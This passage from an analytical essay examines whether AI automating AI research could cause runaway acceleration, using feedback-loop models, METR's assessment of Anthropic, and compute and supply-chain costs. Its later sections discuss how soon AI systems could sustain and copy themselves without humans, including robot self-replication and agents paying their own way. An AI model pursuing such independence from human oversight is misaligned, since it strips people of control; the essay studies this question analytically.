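- c is the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency.

f and p are hard to measure separately. But if f is less than 1, as it seems to be, we can subtract f from both sides and divide by 1 − f to get r × u × c > 1, where r is p ÷ (1 − f). Cunningham and colleagues call r the return to research. It measures what researchers get for extra effort relative to how quickly ideas become harder to find.

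The return to research, r, is easier to estimate from history. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, research effort must be growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple each year, r is 1.

### Adding the economy

This condition holds the number of chips constant. Four more quantities describe the economic loop:

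- m is the response of the AI budget to capability.
- t and d are the responses of capability to training compute and data.
- k is the share of research effort that comes from compute, including both experiments and the running of AI researchers.

With these included, acceleration sustains itself if

(r × u × c) + m × (t + d) + (r × c × m × k) > 1

The three terms are the research loop, the route through training and the route through research spending, as in the earlier example with invented figures. The formula assumes that spending on each input rises in proportion to the budget.

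If better AI brings in no extra money, m is zero and both economic routes disappear. AI progress could then accelerate only if r × u × c > 1. Spending can continue when m is zero, but the budget stays the same however good the AI becomes. This could describe a government that keeps its computers running but never buys more.

The economic formula builds on *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek. They consider economies in which several things accumulate at once and each helps produce the others. To test whether growth accelerates, they put the elasticities into a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures how much the whole system amplifies a change. Growth can accelerate even if every feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself alone, because the loops reinforce each other.

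### What the estimates imply

Cunningham and colleagues use rough estimates for the version without the economy. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the laboratories' staff and the world's stock of AI chips, so they take r to be 1.

They measure capability in ECI points and estimate c at about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They get this figure by comparing models' scores with their training compute, assuming that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute.

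With these values, acceleration sustains itself if each ECI point raises research effort by at least 15% (1 ÷ 6.5). For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make researchers at least 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and one well-known study found that it slowed experienced programmers down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Between the two, Anthropic staff reported that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, because the staff probably overestimated their gains and labour is only one part of research.

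The formula uses natural logarithms, so 9% enters as 0.0866, and the strength of the research loop is 1 × 0.0866 × 6.5, or about 0.56. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms would add 4.5 ECI points, which would raise research effort by about 48%. But with r at 1, effort has to rise by 100% to keep progress at the same pace. AI would supply about half of the extra effort needed, and with a fixed stock of computers there would be no other source for the rest.

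Cunningham and colleagues don't calculate how quickly progress would slow down, but their numbers are enough for a rough estimate. Suppose that efficiency is tripling each year when everything except AI capability, including the number of human researchers, freezes. Suppose also that doubling research effort doubles the yearly gain, and that past progress has no direct effect on that gain (p = 1 and f = 0).

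| Case | Time for efficiency to triple | Time for it to rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort keeps growing as before | 1 year | 2.1 years |
| Other inputs freeze and AI helps (loop strength 0.56) | 1.3 years | 3.6 years |
| Other inputs freeze and AI never improves research | 1.8 years | 8.2 years |

So progress would slow but not stop, and AI would greatly affect how much it slowed. By the time efficiency had risen tenfold, it would be growing by about 50% a year instead of tripling annually. The slowdown depends partly on the assumptions about p and f. If both were 0.5, r would still be 1, but efficiency would triple in only 1.1 years and rise tenfold in 2.7 years.

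The effect on capability would be larger, because AI companies now raise capability with more training compute as well as better algorithms. A tenfold gain in efficiency is worth about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best models gain about that much every year. With frozen inputs, one year's progress at the current rate would take 3.6 years.

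### With growing budgets

The result changes if budgets grow with capability. Cunningham and colleagues did not calibrate this version, so this calculation is only an illustration. Suppose that each year AI companies' revenue triples, budgets grow at the same rate, and the best models gain 15 ECI points. If better AI causes all of this growth, each point raises the budget by 7% to 8%, or 0.073 in natural logarithms. Suppose also that compute makes up two-thirds of the cost of research, with data left out.

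The route through training then contributes 0.073 × 6.5, or about 0.48. The route through research spending contributes two-thirds of that, about 0.32. Adding the research loop's 0.56 brings the total to about 1.36, so progress accelerates. If AI has made researchers twice as productive instead of four times, the research loop falls to 0.28 and the total is still about 1.08.

By these rough figures, AI progress accelerates with the economy and slows down without it. But the calculation credits every extra dollar of revenue to better AI. Revenue also grows because customers take time to adopt existing models and because sales teams win new business. For progress to accelerate, better AI would have to explain at least a little over half of the growth in revenue in the fourfold case, and more than nine-tenths in the twofold case.

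Revenue has recently grown faster than the example assumes. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. If the example used the 2025 figure, the two economic routes alone would add up to more than 1, so progress would accelerate even if AI did no research. This implication is a reason to doubt that improved capability caused all of the revenue growth.

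The calculation also assumes that companies can buy as many chips as they can afford. If chip makers couldn't keep up with demand, bigger budgets would partly raise prices. And revenue is a crude measure of the budgets of companies funded largely by outside investment.

### How firm the estimates are

In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

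How fast algorithmic efficiency grows could by itself change the answer. Published estimates range from 1.5-fold a year for training small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples each year, the strength of the research loop would be between about 0.21 and 1.18 across these estimates. At the top of that range, AI could accelerate on a fixed stock of computers.

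But the tenfold estimate is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year. Together with a tenfold gain in efficiency, that should add about 25 ECI points a year, far more than the 15 or so that Epoch AI measures. A threefold gain would add about 17, which is closer. Algorithms may also have improved in ways that the index does not measure.

Research effort is also uncertain. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI systems that write code for its staff had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has been growing faster than assumed, the return to research is lower than 1 and the feedback loop is weaker.

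On the other hand, each ECI point may be worth more to researchers than it used to be. GPT-1 and GPT-2 were no use in a laboratory, but the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 saved researchers a lot of work. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is still increasing. If so, an average over 16 points understates the value of the latest one, and the loop could pass the threshold without anything else changing. They calculate that each point would have to be worth 15% instead of 9% for this to happen, which is less than a twofold increase. Naam is much more pessimistic and estimates a five- to tenfold shortfall.

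### If machines did all the research

The 9% figure comes from people who use AI as an assistant. A laboratory with no human researchers might behave differently.

Ord shows how with a short derivation. If AI systems do all the research, the number of researchers equals the amount of compute (C) multiplied by the efficiency with which it runs them (A). In the Jones model, the yearly gain in efficiency is proportional to

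(C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here λ measures how strongly progress responds to the number of researchers. It is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If C is fixed, the yearly gain is proportional to A raised to the power 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if this exponent is greater than 1, that is, if λ is greater than β.

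These are the same quantities as before under different names (λ is p, and β is 1 − f), so the condition is that the return to research is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1. Full automation would therefore put a laboratory with fixed computers almost exactly on the boundary between speeding up and slowing down, so a small error in either growth rate could reverse the conclusion.

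Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also starts from full automation and asks whether this kind of return is high enough. As Cunningham and colleagues report, their study of past software progress suggests that this progress would not have sustained its own acceleration without the extra feedback from AI.

Ord points out that such models describe an explosion in labour more than in intelligence, because greater efficiency adds AI researchers without making them more intelligent. He regards the result as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. He also shows that the models predict either fizzling out or shooting to infinity because of the form of their equation. If the yearly gain were proportional to A × log(A), for example, efficiency would eventually outgrow any exponential but remain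 finite on every future date.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to counting researchers as interchangeable. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same objection applies to copies of a mediocre AI system.

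Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of compute. Because the tasks depend on each other, neither kind of progress is enough alone. If AI could do half the tasks, even unlimited compute would make research only about six times as productive with Tadepalli's numbers, since people would still have to do the other half. If it could do 90% of them, the limit would be more than 360 times. But if AI learned to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the laboratory would have to spread the same computers over more work.

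An explosion requires the return on each kind of progress to exceed 1. A return of 1 on efficiency, for instance, means that each doubling of cumulative research doubles the amount of machine labour. Tadepalli takes the growth of capability from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and the growth of efficiency from earlier studies. The estimated return is 3.45 on capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 on efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

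Tadepalli ran the model many times with values drawn from the plausible range of each input, and 49% of the runs ended in an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker side in 80% of them. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth exploded, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. So how fast algorithms become more efficient, which is uncertain, has the largest effect on both this calculation and the simpler one by Cunningham and colleagues.

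Tadepalli's 49% is higher than the weak research loop of 2026 might suggest, because the model extrapolates to a future in which AI does nearly all the tasks. It also includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli makes clear that the model can't show whether a shortage of compute for training or experiments would prevent an explosion.

### Experiments need computers too

A laboratory with a fixed stock of computers has to share them between AI researchers and the experiments those researchers want to run. How much this matters depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, which they can sometimes do by designing a cleverer experiment or working out the answer from theory. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily labour can replace compute. When it is high, a laboratory can make up for scarce compute with more labour. When it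 is zero, labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, so adding researchers without adding chips achieves nothing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from how AI companies' use of each responded to changes in their relative price. They got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the baseline version, researchers and compute were good substitutes, so compute would not necessarily hold up an acceleration. The other version accounted for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments at the scale of the best models, and in that version the elasticity was close to zero. They had little data on the companies' research compute and wages. In a later paper with Cunningham, they call the findings inconclusive.

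A fixed stock of computers would ease this problem a little. The largest training runs would stop growing, so the compute needed for a full-scale experiment would stop rising, and more efficient algorithms might reduce it. But the number of AI researchers wanting to run experiments would still increase.

Some improvements may also work only if compute keeps growing. As Cunningham and colleagues report, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms for the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. If a new method saves more compute in larger models, part of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from building larger models.

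Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and efficiency. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute. If it raises efficiency from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further, to 1,000, leaves capability at 10,000 because compute is now the smaller number. Once efficiency has reached 100, research done by machines could greatly increase it without producing better AI.

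Nobody thinks the extreme case is accurate, and research might change direction once compute stopped growing. But the formula shows why a laboratory can't safely extrapolate from years when compute grew to years when it stays fixed.

A burst of progress could also end because AI is good at improving only part of the process. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. If they make that step 100 times as efficient, the whole process still needs just over half the original compute, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Some steps also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, low-level code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which could produce growth spurts followed by stalls.

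Data could run short too. A laboratory may benefit only once from filtering out bad training text. Practice exercises for its models might offer more room for improvement, and AI systems could help write them.

### Evidence from inside the companies

The companies' own figures leave little doubt that AI is speeding up parts of their research. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a test of choosing the next step in AI research, its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with half the time for its models from the previous year.

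Code is only part of research, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from standard economic models that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) in the spring estimated that AI raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times.

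People aren't very good at judging this. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions, and earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. METR also criticised the report for leaving out the possibility that AI could accelerate research a lot before automating all of it.

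The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Patel cites for a doubling of Anthropic's pace. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate would have been about 1.7 without Anthropic's unreleased models.

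The result depends on how METR analysed the scores. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which might exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow.

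METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains the reasoning that METR could share, which is that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

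A research loop could double the pace of progress while companies kept buying chips, and still be too weak to maintain that pace, let alone increase it, after they stopped. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, a loop of strength 0.56 means that each step of progress leads to another 0.56 of a step, which leads to 0.56 of that, and so on. Those steps add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. If staff and compute kept growing at their old rates, capability would therefore eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast. This follows from their model, but they don't calculate it.

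The doubling doesn't prove that the loop is weak either, because a loop stronger than 1 would also double the pace before increasing it further. To tell a weak loop from a strong one, we would need to know whether the pace levels off.

METR's finding counts against the most pessimistic view of experiments, that labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions. If that were true, AI labour could not have doubled the pace of progress unless compute had also started growing faster. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. But companies use separate compute for experiments, and the published findings don't show whether its growth sped up.

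In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the study. Capability depends on both algorithms and compute, and compute is not growing any faster than before, so algorithms have to improve at more than twice the old rate, perhaps two to three times after allowing for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important, labour has to increase by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or about four to nine times. Because faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, she thinks the necessary increase in labour by October might have been about tenfold.

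Her estimate is close to the staff's own. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put their gain at about twelvefold, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

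A twelvefold gain would be very close to the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. The threshold is a logarithmic gain of 1 ÷ 6.5 per ECI point, or nearly twelvefold over 16 points. The internal model scores higher than Opus 4.8, so the gain is spread over more than 16 points and the average gain per point is probably still below the threshold. But the latest step may be above it, because a doubling in productivity between Mythos 5 and the internal model would exceed the threshold if the internal model is less than 4.5 points ahead. If the polls were reliable, that would be the first sign of a research loop strong enough to do without the economy, but they probably aren't.

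Cotra suggests, more alarmingly, that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its researchers changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in this conclusion. Both forecasts concern a company that expects to keep buying compute.

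AI was also still mostly an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

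A company could test how much its research depends on compute without waiting for its funding to disappear. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, and comparing how much progress they make. Using AI labour instead of human labour would make the trial cheaper. The company could also ask its research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both, which would be cheaper still.

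## Whether machines could supply and pay for their own chips and power

Even if a laboratory stopped expanding, its computers would need electricity, repairs and eventually replacement. Adding computers also takes mines, chip factories, construction crews and power plants. Without human investors and customers, machines would have to do this work themselves or earn enough to pay people for it.

### What it costs to keep a data centre running

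Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, was the second-largest AI data centre in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Its computing equipment can draw about 946 megawatts, somewhat more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Running at that level all year, it would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost about $500 million at $60 per megawatt-hour.

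In its cost model for a large American data centre, Epoch AI assumes 14% extra power for cooling and other overheads, 71% utilization, and a price of about $83 per megawatt-hour. With those figures, Colossus 2's electricity would cost about $560 million a year.

That is very little compared with the cost of the site, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts at $35.8 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, of which $30 billion goes on chips and the equipment around them. In the same proportion, Colossus 2 would contain about $24 billion of this hardware. If it lasted five years, replacing it at the original price would cost about $5 billion a year, roughly ten times the electricity bill.

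Replacements might be much cheaper than the originals. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. At that rate, equivalent hardware would cost about $4 billion in total after five years. But chips get cheaper because manufacturers invest in better ones, and they would invest less if their customers disappeared.

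Chips also break. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, reports that IBM saw failure rates of 2% to 5% a month and that many repairs needed the manufacturer. At those rates, without repairs, 54% to 78% of the hardware would still work after a year, and 16% to 48% after three years.

Useful computing power could fall faster than that, because thousands of chips work together on a training run and one chip's failure can interrupt the rest. When Meta trained its OPT-175B language model, dealing with failures took up 56% of the training time. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projects that large systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cope with failures of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. But a failed server may have only one bad part, so technicians could keep some servers running with parts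 from others.

Companies often replace working chips because newer ones do the same job more cheaply and their rivals will buy them. An owner with no rivals could use old chips until they failed, so breakdowns would matter more than age.

### What would stop first

If people stopped paying, expansion would stop first. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2, a data center owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, will grow by about 60% by early 2027, at a cost of another $22 billion. SpaceXAI could cancel that expansion and keep running the computers it already has.

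Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing at Colossus 2 and an older site, Colossus, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-centre projects. Twelve days of those payments would cover Colossus 2's electricity for a year, but either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Without customers, the owner would have to pay for power, staff and repairs from savings or by selling some of its equipment. A government could easily afford the electricity and keep the site running for a few years, until too many chips had failed.

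If people stopped working, the electricity would probably fail within hours or days. xAI's Colossus 2 data centre gets power from gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. When campaigners asked a court to shut the turbines down, the company replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. The turbines need gas from pipelines that people monitor and repair, and even very capable software can't mend a pipeline without robots or someone to hire.

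### From the mine to the data centre

Machines that wanted to expand would need a much longer supply chain. People still work at every stage of it.

| Stage | What it supplies | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | Quartz, copper and other materials | Run and repair equipment, often at remote sites |
| Chip-making machinery | Lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon | Assemble, install and service the machines |
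| Chip fabrication | Processors and memory | Find faults, adjust settings and repair equipment |
| Construction | Buildings, wiring and cooling | Most of the physical work |
| Power | Fuel, turbines and transmission lines | Drill wells, build plants and repair lines |
| Operation | Working servers | Replace failed parts |

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs a few thousand construction workers for about two years. Each stage in the table also depends on its own suppliers, such as the companies that make tyres for mining trucks. Ajeya Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, though nobody has mapped the whole supply chain.

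Even companies with plenty of money can't expand as fast as they want. Three manufacturers make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. One of them, Micron, said in December 2025 that it had sold its entire 2026 supply and could meet only half to two-thirds of the demand from several important customers. New memory factories take years to build.

Grid connections are slow too. A typical American power plant that opened in 2023 had asked to connect almost five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. SpaceXAI avoided some of that delay by installing its own turbines, but then faced a lawsuit over permits. The large sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took, or were expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt.

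Local opposition can stop a site altogether, and over three years developers cancelled $85 billion of projects, about twice the cost of Colossus 2. Better AI might speed up a chip factory or design a cheaper turbine, but it wouldn't necessarily persuade local residents to accept a site.

### Robots that build robots

If machines took over physical work as well, robot factories could build more robot factories. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought call the resulting growth an industrial explosion. They expect it to begin after AI has automated most mental work, because data on physical tasks is expensive to gather and the real world is less predictable than software. It would also be slower at first. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, while a new robot design would take years to manufacture in those numbers.

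Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. People might wear cameras and microphones while AI advised them, improved factory layouts and coordinated complicated projects. They estimate that workers could become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. Office workers moving to manual jobs might also double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes could raise physical output about tenfold.

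In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. The main uncertainty is how long they would take to double in number. Davidson and Hadshar assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it, and they estimate the doubling time in two ways:

- **From factories.** American manufacturers produce about half the value of their own buildings and equipment each year, so they could reproduce them in about two years if they made nothing else. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.
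- **From a robot's earnings.** A robot that worked day and night, twice as productively as an average labourer, could do $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in about five months. But rapid expansion would require new factories, which brings the estimate closer to a year.

Davidson and Hadshar give a doubling time for robots of about a year in their main text, but "a few years" at the end of an appendix. They expect robots to double in number between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first takes one year, then the first three take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. The number of robots grows 512-fold in five and a quarter years. If the first doubling takes three years instead, the same growth takes almost 16 years.

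In the third stage, tiny machines build things from the atomic scale upwards. Davidson and Hadshar use animals to judge how quickly such machines might multiply. Fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks, so they regard days or weeks as a plausible lower limit on the doubling time. Limited energy would eventually stop the growth. If robots were as efficient as human bodies, 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 100 trillion of them.

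Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and some of its assumptions are generous. The calculation based on factories leaves out mines and power plants, which generally need more equipment per dollar of output, so including them would lengthen the doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that growth would slow if one essential kind of equipment improved more slowly than the rest.

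One argument is that shortages of raw materials probably would not cap growth, because people have repeatedly found substitutes or better ways to mine. This is reasonable over the long run, but an economy that doubled every year would have much less time to open a mine or develop a substitute than one growing by 3% a year, which takes more than 20 years to double.

### How soon machines could do without people

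Cotra proposes a stricter test: an AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The AI systems would first have to keep the power on and repair their buildings. They might then make more copies by using their existing chips more efficiently, but eventually they would need new chips, and therefore mines and factories. To last for centuries, they would also have to find new materials, adapt to pollution and protect themselves from dangers such as solar storms.

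Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not pass this test within ten years, and might do so within five. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median estimate of 50 years, with a less than 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never does.

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Lee argues that robot hands are much worse than human ones, which have a rich sense of touch and can handle delicate objects without crushing them. Robots also wear out, and if a motor in the elbow fails after a week, the robot may cost more to repair than it earns. In 2020, Lee visited a company whose delivery robots worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later, the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still far from common.

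Cotra thinks poor control holds back today's humanoid robots more than poor bodies do, so better AI could make them useful quickly. Lee accepts that large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks, though the machines they operate might first need bigger knobs.

AI systems would also need to know how to run chip factories. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the equipment and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers know things that nobody has written down, such as which setting prevents a fault in a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it would be profitable. She also expects future systems to learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

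I find Lee's argument about the last 1% of tasks the most convincing. A specialized robot with a human helper is often cheaper than a robot that can do everything, so companies may automate 99% of a job and have little reason to automate the rest. The remaining tasks are also scattered around the world, and a person needed at a mine in Chile has to be in Chile. Cotra allows that machines might first reach a stage where they need only thousands of people, but Lee thinks they would need far more.

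Her forecast also relies on economic incentives. She expects companies throughout the supply chain to race to automate their own work because automation would be faster and cheaper. If the market for AI collapsed first, they would have much less reason to build the robots that could make AI self-sufficient.

An AI economy that could pay people wouldn't need to pass Cotra's test. It could hire the Chilean miner, as companies do now, and its human suppliers would earn wages and spend them.

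### Who would buy the output

In the 1950s, the American union leader Walter Reuther used to tell a story about visiting an automated Ford factory. A manager asked how he planned to collect union dues from the machines, and Reuther asked how Ford planned to sell them cars. The same objection applies to an economy run by AI. If people have no wages, they can't buy what the machines make, and companies seem to have no reason to make it.

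Money that companies don't pay in wages goes to somebody else. Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods and pays $60 to workers and $40 to owners. Automation then moves $30 from workers to owners. Total sales needn't fall if the owners spend the extra $30 on luxuries or more data centres. If they hold half of it as cash and nobody borrows it, companies sell $15 less than before and probably cut production.

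A fall in demand could therefore cause a serious slump while machines were replacing workers. Governments could give people money and central banks could cut interest rates, but they might act too late or do too little. A slump would matter for AI because investors are paying for data centres and computing equipment in the expectation of selling their services, mostly to people and to businesses with human customers. This investment reached 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If customers ran out of money, investors might stop buying chips long before machines could make their own.

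In 1937, John von Neumann published a growth model that shows how an economy could run without consumers in the long run. In the model, industries turn inputs into outputs in fixed proportions, and natural resources never run out. Workers consume only what they need to keep working, which counts as a cost of production, like fuel. The economy reinvests everything else.

A simple version has two goods, robots and steel. Making ten robots wears out two robots and uses six tonnes of steel. Making ten tonnes of steel wears out three robots and uses five tonnes of steel. The economy starts with 100 robots and 200 tonnes of steel:

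- 25 robots and 75 tonnes of steel go into making 125 new robots.
- 75 robots and 125 tonnes of steel go into making 250 new tonnes of steel.

After a year in which nobody has bought anything for their own enjoyment, the economy has 125 robots and 250 tonnes of steel. Both have grown by 25%, so it can do the same again on a larger scale, and after ten years it will be more than nine times as large.

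The model also has prices. If a robot costs the same as a tonne of steel, the inputs for ten robots are worth eight tonnes of steel and the robots are worth ten. Making robots therefore returns 25%, as does making steel, and the economy grows at the same rate. Human consumption would slow growth to 12.5% if people took a tenth of the output each year, and would stop it if they took a fifth.

The steel and robot companies in "Ascended Economy?" work in much the same way. But the example shows only that such growth is possible. Real mines run out of good ore, and the example includes no reason for anyone to want more robots and steel forever.

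In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2019), the economist Anton Korinek describes people and AI systems alike as entities that use scarce resources, supply services to the economy and behave in ways that economists can model. AI systems need electricity and chips, much as workers need food and housing. Korinek describes an extreme case in which AI systems produce and use all of the economy's output, and he concludes that economic activity doesn't require human demand.

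His conclusion seems right as a matter of accounting. A data centre's order for chips brings a manufacturer revenue, just as a family's order for a car does. But in 2026, people own the data centres and order the chips because they expect a return. To be customers in their own right, AI systems would need to control money or resources and have goals that led them to spend them.

### AI agents that pay their own way

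An AI agent could earn money by selling its work, and the computing it needs is fairly cheap. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing power. Epoch's cost model, which includes the cost of capital, gives about $8.5 million a year per megawatt. For Colossus 2, that is about $7,200 a year per H100 equivalent, or 83 cents an hour. If the hardware lasted only three years, that would rise to about $11,000 a year. An advanced model needs several chips at once, but it can serve many customers at the same time.

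So an agent that reliably did an hour of skilled work in an hour could probably cover its costs, but reliability is difficult. Toby Ord has suggested that an agent is about equally likely to fail in each hour of a task, so its chance of success falls quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time at jobs that take a person 12 hours, roughly what the best systems managed in early 2026. Suppose also, with invented prices, that computing costs $20 for each hour a person would need, and that a person would charge $100 an hour.

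| Length of job for a person | Agent's chance of success | Average computing cost per success | Person's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 50% | $480 | $1,200 |
| 24 hours | 25% | $1,920 | $2,400 |
| 48 hours | 6% | $15,360 | $4,800 |

The agent makes a good profit on the shortest job and a huge loss on the longest. Halving the price of computing wouldn't make the 48-hour job profitable, but doubling the job length at which the agent succeeds half the time would. If agents became less likely to fail as they got further into a job, long jobs would cost less than estimated here.

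Someone also has to check which attempts succeeded. If a person spent two hours checking each attempt at the 24-hour job, at $100 an hour, the checks would add $800 to the cost and turn the agent's profit into a loss. It will therefore be easiest for agents to support themselves where a computer can check the work, as it often can in programming.

The agent would also have to find customers, and early attempts to let AI run a business went badly. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. The model sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to people who asked, and lost roughly a fifth of its starting money in about a month. That December, Anthropic reported that newer models had mostly stopped losing money, although people still restocked the shelves. In January 2026, Cotra still listed running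 a profitable vending machine as something Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't do. Models have improved a lot since then, so these trials are weak evidence about what agents could earn by late 2026.

AI companies' revenue is better evidence that customers will pay for work done by machines, but the companies receive the money, and their staff negotiate the contracts and handle complaints.

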